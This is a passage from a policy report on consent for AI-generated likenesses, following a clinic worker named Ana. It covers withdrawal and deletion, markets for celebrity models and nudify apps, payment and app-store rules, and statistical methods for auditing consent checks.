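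Existing videos can stay in use after a grant expires. An actor's grant for one film can end on the last day of production while the film stays in cinemas. A grant should state whether expiry ends only the making of new videos or also the showing of existing ones. Ana's ends both, because the videos give current medical advice in her name and she can't correct them once she has gone.

A dead person can't withdraw consent, so the provider should stop generating new depictions when it learns of the death, unless the person chose otherwise while alive. What happens to existing material then depends on the person's recorded wishes and any objections from relatives. Nobody may think to tell an avatar company that a user has died, and the GDPR does not cover dead people's data. Yearly renewal also limits the harm in these cases, because consent lapses when the person doesn't answer the renewal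 message.

### Ana's last day

Ana leaves her job at the clinic on a Wednesday, and her grant ends that day. The provider won't know she has left unless somebody tells it. The clinic closes her staff account, which triggers the end of the grant. In case the clinic forgets, she also taps "withdraw" on her phone on the way home.

| When | What stops | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Within a minute | New videos of Ana, including one that a colleague requested at 4:59; playback of videos that the provider streams to patients | Software that checks her record each time |
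| Within 48 hours | Her recording and embeddings on the provider's working systems; copies on the clinic's website and waiting-room screen | Her confirming the deletion, and the clinic doing its part |
| Within months | Backups; any add-on that the provider must retrain without her; public copies that other sites agree to remove | The provider's schedule and the sites' goodwill |
| Never | Clips that patients filmed or saved; models that strangers trained on those clips; bad advice that somebody already followed | Nothing she or the provider can do |

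The choice between streaming and downloading matters more than any deletion tool. If patients watch the videos from the provider's servers, changing one status setting stops them all. If the clinic downloaded 50 files in the first month, someone there has to find and delete each one. The clinic also needs a leaflet or a colleague's video ready for Ana's patients, because some will be halfway through a course of exercises.

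The 48-hour deadline in this timeline is a promise based on the American rule for intimate images, and no law requires it for Ana's videos. Under the GDPR, a company must erase data without undue delay and normally has a month to tell the person what it has done, but a provider that can delete a recording in an afternoon has no good reason to take a month.

### What to promise at enrolment

A provider cannot truthfully promise "You can delete your likeness at any time," because it does not control every copy. It could instead tell Ana: "You can stop new videos within a minute. We will delete your recordings within 48 hours of your confirmation, and from our backups within 90 days. We will remove the videos we host and tell the clinic to delete its copies. We cannot recover copies that other people have saved." The provider should show her this before she records anything, since the last sentence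 may change her mind.

The provider should not promise to remove a person from a large model's parameters, because nobody can yet reliably show that such a removal has worked. It can promise not to train on her recordings in the first place.

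## Depictions made where nobody checks

All the checks described so far depend on a provider that runs them. Even after Ana withdraws her consent, the former patient who copied her photo can avoid the checks by downloading an open image model to his own computer, where no software reads her consent record, or by paying about a dollar to a website whose operators never ask about consent.

### Add-on models of real people

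In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many models of real people anyone could download by collecting the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, most of them LoRA add-ons. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years, an average of roughly 430 downloads per model. One uploader had posted 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

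The tag covers more than film stars. Over 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups.

Uploaders choose their own tags, so Hawkins and colleagues also sorted a sample by hand. They read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular models built on Stable Diffusion or the newer Flux. They judged that about 2,080 were intended to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of these depicted women. Such models made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

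These counts are weak evidence of how people used the models. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The researchers did not generate images, for ethical reasons, and could not count privately shared models.

According to the descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues read, 20 photos and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can be enough to make such a model. If the former patient saved one of Ana's exercise videos before he left the clinic, he probably has enough frames.

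Hugging Face's rules already banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found no reference to consent in any model description they examined. They suggest that hosting sites require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. This requirement would stop most of these uploads, but it would do less to protect someone who did consent. Once people can download a model of Ana, no provider checks their requests against the uses she agreed to, so her consent to publishing the model would in effect be consent to everything anyone makes with it.

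Civitai changed its rules in May 2025, when it was losing its card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking cards on 23 May. The day before, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones, because its prospective payment partners required this. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that makers of celebrity models had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so most had no income to protect, while the company had income from selling memberships and credits.

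Some of the models soon reappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of deleted Civitai pages with links to copies on Hugging Face. Other makers moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions on celebrity depictions in July 2025, again under pressure from payment companies. If all 5,000 models on Hugging Face came from Civitai, they would equal about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted there. Nobody knows how many more are on other sites, and the ban did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

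### The nudify market

People who want a fake nude of someone they know rarely need an add-on model, because a nudify service needs only a photo. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that make nude or sexual images from uploaded photos of real people. It found them through ordinary search engines, so the real number is probably higher. Together the 181 sites received over 40 million unique visitors a month, although someone who uses several sites may be counted more than once. Most sites offer a few free images and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 each. Of the 163 sites that appeared accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were adults.

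Estimates of the nudification market's value differ enormously because they cover different things. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reviewed 85 sites and put the trade at up to $36 million a year. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026) identified 135 phone apps with a combined $3.9 billion in revenue and 5.5 billion downloads. It counted any app that, in testing, undressed a woman in a photo or put her into sexual material. Many of the apps are probably general photo and video editors whose customers mostly want something else, in which case most of the $3.9 billion has little to do with nudification. For the people depicted, though, it hardly matters whether an app was built for this purpose or just fails to prevent it.

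Other apps hide what they do. In November 2026 WIRED revealed a network of more than 400 apps and websites. Some posed as fitness trainers, language courses or animal portrait generators but could load a different interface from an outside server, according to Radar Digital's *More than 400 AI apps and sites were hiding abusive deepfakes* (2026). Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reports that the investigation traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

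Operators of nudifiers find many of their customers through large platforms. Although Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025, it ran more than 25,000 ads for nudifiers that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026). In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Mantzarlis (2026) counted at least 11,000 more by early September 2026. Some advertisers apparently took customers' money and delivered no nudes.

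### Record-keeping and card payments

Lawmakers and payment companies regulated pornography long before they had to deal with generated nudes. In the United States, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2257, makes it a crime for producers of sexually explicit material not to verify performers' identities and ages and keep the records for inspection. The law does not require them to check whether performers agreed to the film or its distribution, so even perfect records would not have exposed GirlsDoPorn's lie to performers about distribution. These checks cannot work for nudify services, because the woman in the photo is not there to show an identity document.

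Mastercard went further and required consent. It had stopped payments on Pornhub in December 2020. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced on Mastercard's behalf that adult sites would need "clear, unambiguous and documented consent" for what they publish. The rules took effect on 15 October 2021, according to *Mastercard’s New Rules* (2021), and bind the banks that process a site's card payments. The version in Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) includes these requirements for sites that accept uploads:

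- The site must check the uploader's government identity document, and check that it belongs to the uploader.
- The uploader must verify the age and identity of everyone depicted, and keep their written consent to being depicted, to public distribution and, where users can download the material, to downloading.
- The site must review everything before publication.
- Anyone depicted can ask for removal, and the site must then confirm that the person consented. If it cannot, it must remove the material at once. If the site disputes a claim that the consent is legally void, a neutral body decides at the site's expense.

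The uploader keeps the consent forms, so at publication the site may have only the uploader's attestation that they exist, though it has checked the uploader's identity. The removal rule is stronger, because a site that cannot show consent must take the material down, and a woman who complains does not have to prove that she never agreed. A host of add-on models or generated videos could adopt this rule now.

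Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* describes a similar duty to keep records of age and consent. Its ban on nonconsensual sexual content also covers computer-generated material. According to Feebeck's *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* (2026), Visa also requires sellers of AI-generated adult content to use the same high-risk category as other adult sites, which brings higher fees and closer scrutiny.

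The rules were hard on lawful performers. In *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies told the FTC that some platforms had closed and others had removed lawful material as a precaution. They cited AVN Stars, which stopped paying creators in January 2022 and planned to close that April. In a survey of 105 creators, 90% reported at least one harm from the policy, such as a closed account or an interrupted payment. The survey was small, and the ACLU was asking the FTC to act against Mastercard. The ACLU also argued that nobody had shown any benefit from the policy, which is hard to rebut without before-and-after figures on nonconsensual videos.

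Payment companies' rules also restricted sexual content where no real person's consent was at issue. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that the creator platform Fansly banned much material featuring human-like animal characters because payment processors classed some of it as simulated bestiality. Meanwhile, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that the payment company Stripe refused adult performers while serving sites that made fake porn of real people. A rule against all adult content can therefore punish consenting performers without stopping sites that depict people without their consent.

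Card rules have less force over services that don't need cards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many nudify sites display familiar payment logos but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency of the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so Apple and Google could cut off some of this money. Mastercard dealt with a similar indirect route in 2022, when it told banks to stop serving TrafficJunky, an advertising business that appeared to fund Pornhub (Mastercard, 2022).

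### App stores and lawsuits

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps but have struggled to keep them out. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps in March 2026 but could no longer find them with the same search terms in June. That October, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores from accounts for a 13-year-old boy. The stores blocked words such as "nudify" and "deepnude", but searches for terms like "face swap" and "AI video generator" still led to apps that undressed women in test photos. Parental controls made little difference because both companies base age ratings on what developers attest about their own apps.

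Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. Google suspended the apps that broke its rules. Apple later removed 19 services after WIRED's investigation. Removing an app from the store does not disable it on phones that already have it, as the Tech Transparency Project confirmed on its test phones.

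An app store that reviews an app only once, before release, cannot catch a developer who later turns a fitness app into a nudifier. Reviewers would have to retest apps regularly with a test photo, using ordinary accounts that developers cannot recognise as theirs. Testing every app this way would be expensive, but stores could start with the apps that accept photos of people.

Lawsuits can reach operators directly, as when San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 22 nudifiers. According to Indicator's *San Francisco’s city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, the case produced two settlements and shut down 11 websites in California, though some may still serve people elsewhere. The EU's ban on nudification tools was only days old in early December 2026, too new to judge.

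The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a fairly small number of groups run many nudifier sites and that the sites share hosting, so action against one group or host could affect several sites at once. Large companies also supply some of the infrastructure. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that five of ten leading nudifiers used services from the internet company Cloudflare, and six let people sign in with a Google account. Google could withdraw that sign-in quickly, without proving a case in court.

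### Whether abuse only moves

Critics argue that strict checks will burden honest requesters while abusers move to sites with no checks, no logs, no watermarks and nobody to answer a complaint. Nudify sites' use of cryptocurrency and the reappearance of Civitai's models on Hugging Face support this argument. Operators also adapt their marketing. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes advertisements that replace explicit wording with hints and censored pictures, and a network of about 45,000 probably automated accounts that promoted one nudifier on X.

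Traffic to nudifiers has also continued despite enforcement. Ten leading nudifiers received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its earlier monthly average. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing deepfake pornography, had closed in the meantime, but the growth does not show that its visitors moved to the ten nudifiers, because it mainly distributed videos and they make images.

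Most abuse seems to depend on convenience. School cases spread in 2023, when a single photo and an internet connection became enough to make a depiction. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux appeared. Operators would probably not keep buying thousands of advertisements if every customer were determined to find them anyway. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 25% of visits to the ten largest sites came from unpaid search results, which search engines could stop showing.

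The cases from 2023 and 2024 show that use grows when tools get easier, but people who already know where to go may not stop when a tool gets harder to find. Direct visits, for instance from people who typed the address or had saved it, made up 52.4% of visits to the ten largest sites. Social media brought 3.6% and display advertisements 2.7%. None of the studies measured how many images people made before and after a restriction, so the share of abusers who give up is unknown.

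A restriction can help even if most abusers move to another service. Suppose 1,000 people a month use a lawful service to make videos of others who never agreed. When the service adds a live face check, 700 of them go elsewhere and 300 give up. If each of those 300 would have targeted a different person, there would be up to 300 fewer victims. The gain would be smaller if some of the 700 made worse material on their new service than the old one allowed, such as nudes instead of fake endorsements. This risk hardly arises with people who wanted nudes to begin with, because a reputable service should refuse unverified requests for them anyway.

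The case for closing easy routes to abuse is therefore stronger than the case for adding heavier checks to services that already refuse the worst requests. Removing a nudify app or its advertisements has almost no effect on honest users, so even a small drop in abuse would justify it. A stricter face check on Ana's avatar service delays or excludes some genuine users, so the provider should be able to show that the check stops enough impostors to justify those delays and exclusions.

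Neither measure stops the former patient if he trains a model of Ana at home. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, recent British legislation covers making intimate images without consent as well as sharing them, so the police could act if they learned he had made a nude image of her. If he instead makes a video in which she sells painkillers, she will probably have no practical remedy until he publishes it.

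## Testing whether the checks work

A provider that makes genuine users take a face check should be able to show what the check achieves. Regulators, auditors and customers such as Ana's clinic need figures that show this. They should agree on the measures before testing starts, so that the provider can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

### Six measures

| Measure | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
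| False allow rate | Requests allowed without a valid grant ÷ all test requests without a valid grant | Plant requests for people who refused, withdrew or never enrolled, and for uses outside a grant |
| False block rate | Covered requests that the system blocked or held ÷ all covered test requests | Plant requests that a grant plainly covers |
| Out-of-scope rate | Released outputs that break the grant ÷ released outputs examined | Draw real outputs at random and have a person compare each with the grant |
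| Withdrawal delay | Time of the last output − time of the withdrawal | Withdraw test grants while requests keep arriving |
| Coverage | Depictions of real people that went through a check ÷ all depictions of real people | Sample outputs where viewers see them, then look for each one in the log |
| Understanding | Enrolled people who correctly describe their grant ÷ enrolled people asked | Question a random sample some weeks after enrolment |

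A system's false allow rate is the share of requests lacking a grant that it wrongly allows, and its out-of-scope rate is the share of released videos that lack a grant. The two can differ widely because the out-of-scope rate also depends on how many requests lack a grant. If the false allow rate is 2% and one request in 100 lacks a grant, about one released video in 5,000 will lack one. If half the requests lack a grant, about one in 50 will.

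A system that refuses everything has a false allow rate of zero, so an auditor should never accept a false allow rate without the false block rate at the same settings. Ren also counted a request for verification as a false block when the record already covered the use. This is sensible because Ana would get a needless question, but a hold does less harm than a refusal, so the auditor should report the two separately.

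For withdrawal of consent, the longest delay matters more than the average, because a system using one forgotten copy of the consent record can keep producing videos long after the others have stopped. The auditor should also check what the system does rather than what its settings page displays, as in the cookie audits that counted tracking requests after a refusal.

### What a clean result proves

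Suppose an auditor plants 540 unauthorised requests and the system allows none. If the system's false allow rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^540. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 0.4%, so the auditor can rule that rate out. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 58%, so the auditor can't rule it out.

The usual dividing line is the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

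(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor submits *n* unauthorised requests and the system refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-allow rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. With 540 requests, the bound is about 0.56%, or about 5,600 false allows per million unauthorised requests. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 requests, all refused.

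Repeating a trial adds less evidence than running a new one. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of times each is run, and ρ measures how alike the repeated results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ren's 540 clean runs were 180 situations with three repeats each. If repeats always gave the same answer, the effective number would be 180 and the bound 1.7%. Every picture showed the same person, so as a test of how many people the systems would protect, the sample size is 1 and the exact formula gives a bound of 95%.

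The bound also applies only to the kinds of request tested. When Ren added provenance records, which the 540 runs did not include, the same systems made 13 false allows.

Engineers have long certified machines by running them through tests without a failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) suggests assuming that developers have already tuned their systems to pass. A developer can easily do this with a consent check by making it refuse more requests, which is another reason to measure false blocks in the same session and to keep the planted requests secret until then.

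When a test does produce errors, the auditor needs enough of them to estimate a rate. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, recommends Doddington's Rule of 30, which requires at least 30 errors in independent trials. For a false block rate of 1%, that takes about 3,000 covered requests. According to *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025), measuring an error rate to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 divided by the rate, or 37,000 requests for a 1% rate. A clinic deciding whether to buy the service doesn't need enough precision to distinguish a rate of 1.0% from 1.1%.

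### Errors that fall on particular groups

The face matcher at enrolment can make more false matches, or miss more genuine people, in some groups than in others. NIST explains that false matches come mainly from faces that are similar, and occur even with excellent photos. Misses depend heavily on the photography. For instance, dim light can leave dark skin underexposed, or nobody may adjust the camera for a very tall person. A provider can reduce some misses with better photo instructions, but false matches usually call for a better algorithm or a stricter threshold.

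False match rates can differ widely between demographic groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that one system's false match rate on real faces was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for White faces, and 2.5 times as high for women as for men. Seven openly available systems had smaller gaps, with the worst group's rate about 3 times the best group's on photos. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such gaps remained in NIST's latest results.

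Whether a test reveals differences in error rates between groups can depend on the match threshold. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, describes a test of the software that searches the Police National Database. The testers searched about 180,000 police photos for 401 volunteers. At a threshold of 0.9, searches for people who weren't in the database returned no false matches, so the test showed no difference between groups. At 0.8, the share of such searches that returned a false match was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black volunteers was an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. An auditor should therefore test at both the provider's threshold and a looser one, and compare results by combinations of sex and ethnicity.

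A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that only three volunteers triggered false alerts at the threshold some police forces have used, which is too few to compare groups. At a lower threshold, the differences between groups were statistically significant. The laboratory judged the system equitable at the higher threshold, which is reasonable for a police camera that rarely gives false alerts.

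The same reasoning is less convincing when errors are common. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five products that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 people. One product rejected 10.5% of genuine people, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points. The study counted it as equitable because every group fell within that margin, but a product could meet that standard while rejecting 7% of one group and 14% of another. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

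Sampling people in proportion to the population makes this problem worse. Suppose 3,000 impostor attempts all fail, but only 300 of them targeted people from a particular minority. The bound is 0.1% overall and 1% for that group. The auditor should recruit equal numbers from each group, calculate each group's rate, and weight those rates by population share to get the overall rate. Impostors should also resemble their targets. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, since an impostor who looks nothing like Ana is easy to reject.

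The people whose faces are used in the tests need to consent too. An auditor who uploaded strangers' photos to see whether the service would animate them would be depicting people without their consent. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers were police cadets and people from agencies for actors and extras, and they had agreed to let their pictures be used in further evaluations.

### Ways to audit, and what each one misses

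Planted requests are the only method in which the auditor knows the right answer beforehand. The auditor can therefore calculate false allow and false block rates, and repeat the test after every update. The method misses any problem the auditor did not think to test for. A large test also needs software to judge the outputs, and the model that Hoag and colleagues used for this misjudged about a third of images. Software with that error rate can't measure a false allow rate of 1%, so people have to check every apparent false allow and a sample of the rest.

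Reviewing a random sample of the log shows what users ask for, including requests that no auditor would invent. But it misses videos made through a route that doesn't write to the log. Log entries may also be wrong. If the software recorded a Polish video as English, a reviewer who reads only the entry will approve it, so reviewers have to watch the videos.

Independent testers with access to the code, the stored records and a test copy of the service can look for the causes of errors, such as an overnight job that reads an old copy of the consent record. Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning products without such access, so it could establish that some checks were easy to bypass but not why. Testing with access still covers only a few weeks, one version of the software and the parts the provider opens up, and the result depends on the testers' skill.

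Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal harms that nobody expected. But people complain only about depictions they know of, and Ana may never see a video that a colleague shows to one patient. A month without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the checks work. Each complaint is still worth tracing back to the step that failed, because the same fault has probably affected people who didn't notice.

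Biometric test standards cover the enrolment camera. The main one for liveness checks is the second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023). It defines one error rate for attacks mistaken for real people and another for real people mistaken for attacks. A third rate, the most useful for a consent check, is the share of impostor attacks that get past both the liveness check and the face match.

The standard requires testers to calculate attack rates separately for each kind of fake, such as a printed photo or a mask. Its introduction illustrates the reason with two systems facing ten kinds of fake. One detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks on average. The other detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time.

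ISO warns that these rates may not apply to new kinds of fake, that another laboratory may not reproduce them, and that even slight changes to hardware or software can make them useless. A report on last year's app is therefore weak evidence about this year's. The standard also leaves out injection attacks, which often use virtual cameras or phone emulators (ID Tech Wire, *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*). A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers them. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in 2026 (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The equivalent ISO standard is still a working draft. A buyer should ask for results on both kinds of attack, but neither test examines whether the person at the camera understood the grant or could refuse it.

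### An audit of Ana's clinic service

Suppose the chain of forty clinics that took over Ana's employer hires an auditor two months after she left. The auditor uses planted requests, log samples and a test copy of the service. Sixty volunteers from the staff lend their faces, half with darker skin and half with lighter skin. The invented results are:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False allow rate | 9 of 900 planted requests | 1% |
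| False block rate | 30 of 600 planted requests | 3.2% after weighting |
| Out-of-scope rate | 4 of 400 logged videos | 1% |
| Withdrawal delay | 30 test withdrawals | Under a minute for 29, three hours for one |
| Coverage | 390 of 500 published videos | 78% |
| Understanding | 45 of 100 people asked | 45%, or 75% of the 60 who replied |

The planted requests without a valid grant fell into three sets of 300. The system allowed none of the requests that followed a withdrawal and none for forbidden uses such as advertising. It wrongly allowed nine requests (3%) in the third set, which were just outside the scope of the grant. In each of the nine, the auditor had changed the number of repetitions in an approved script, a change that could injure a patient, and the software treated the new script as a repeat of the old one.

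Of the 30 false blocks, 24 affected volunteers with darker skin. The system wrongly blocked 8% of their requests, compared with 2% for the other volunteers. Most of the blocked volunteers with darker skin had enrolled in a dim treatment room, and the system then failed to recognise them in the videos it generated. People with darker skin make up a fifth of the enrolled staff, so the weighted false-block rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. The clinics can fix much of this by adding a lamp and making new recordings.

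The three-hour withdrawal delay came from an overnight job that used a saved copy of the records. The 40 people who didn't reply could all have understood or all misunderstood, so the true share who understood is between 45% and 85% of those asked. People's most common mistake was thinking they would see every video before patients did.

Coverage is the worst result. The auditor took the 500 videos from the patient website and the waiting-room screens, not from the log, and 110 of them had no log entry. Staff had made these with another tool in the same video editor. That tool animates an uploaded photo once the requester ticks a box. The auditor contacted the people in those videos and found that 33 of the 110, or 30%, had not agreed. One was Ana, whose colleague had uploaded her old staff photo after her avatar stopped working.

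The log records about 200 checked videos a day. If these are 78% of the total, staff also make about 56 unchecked videos a day, of which about 17 lack consent. About two of the checked videos a day are out of scope. The auditor concludes that the consent check works reasonably well where it runs, but that the service as a whole fails because staff can bypass the check even by accident.

The most helpful change would be to turn off the photo tool, or to make it hold each request until the person in the photo agrees through a link and passes a live face comparison. Either change could prevent up to 17 of the roughly 19 bad videos a day, while a perfect fix for the altered scripts would prevent at most two. Some staff might switch to an outside video tool, which the log would not record, so the auditor should sample the website and the waiting-room screens again three months later.
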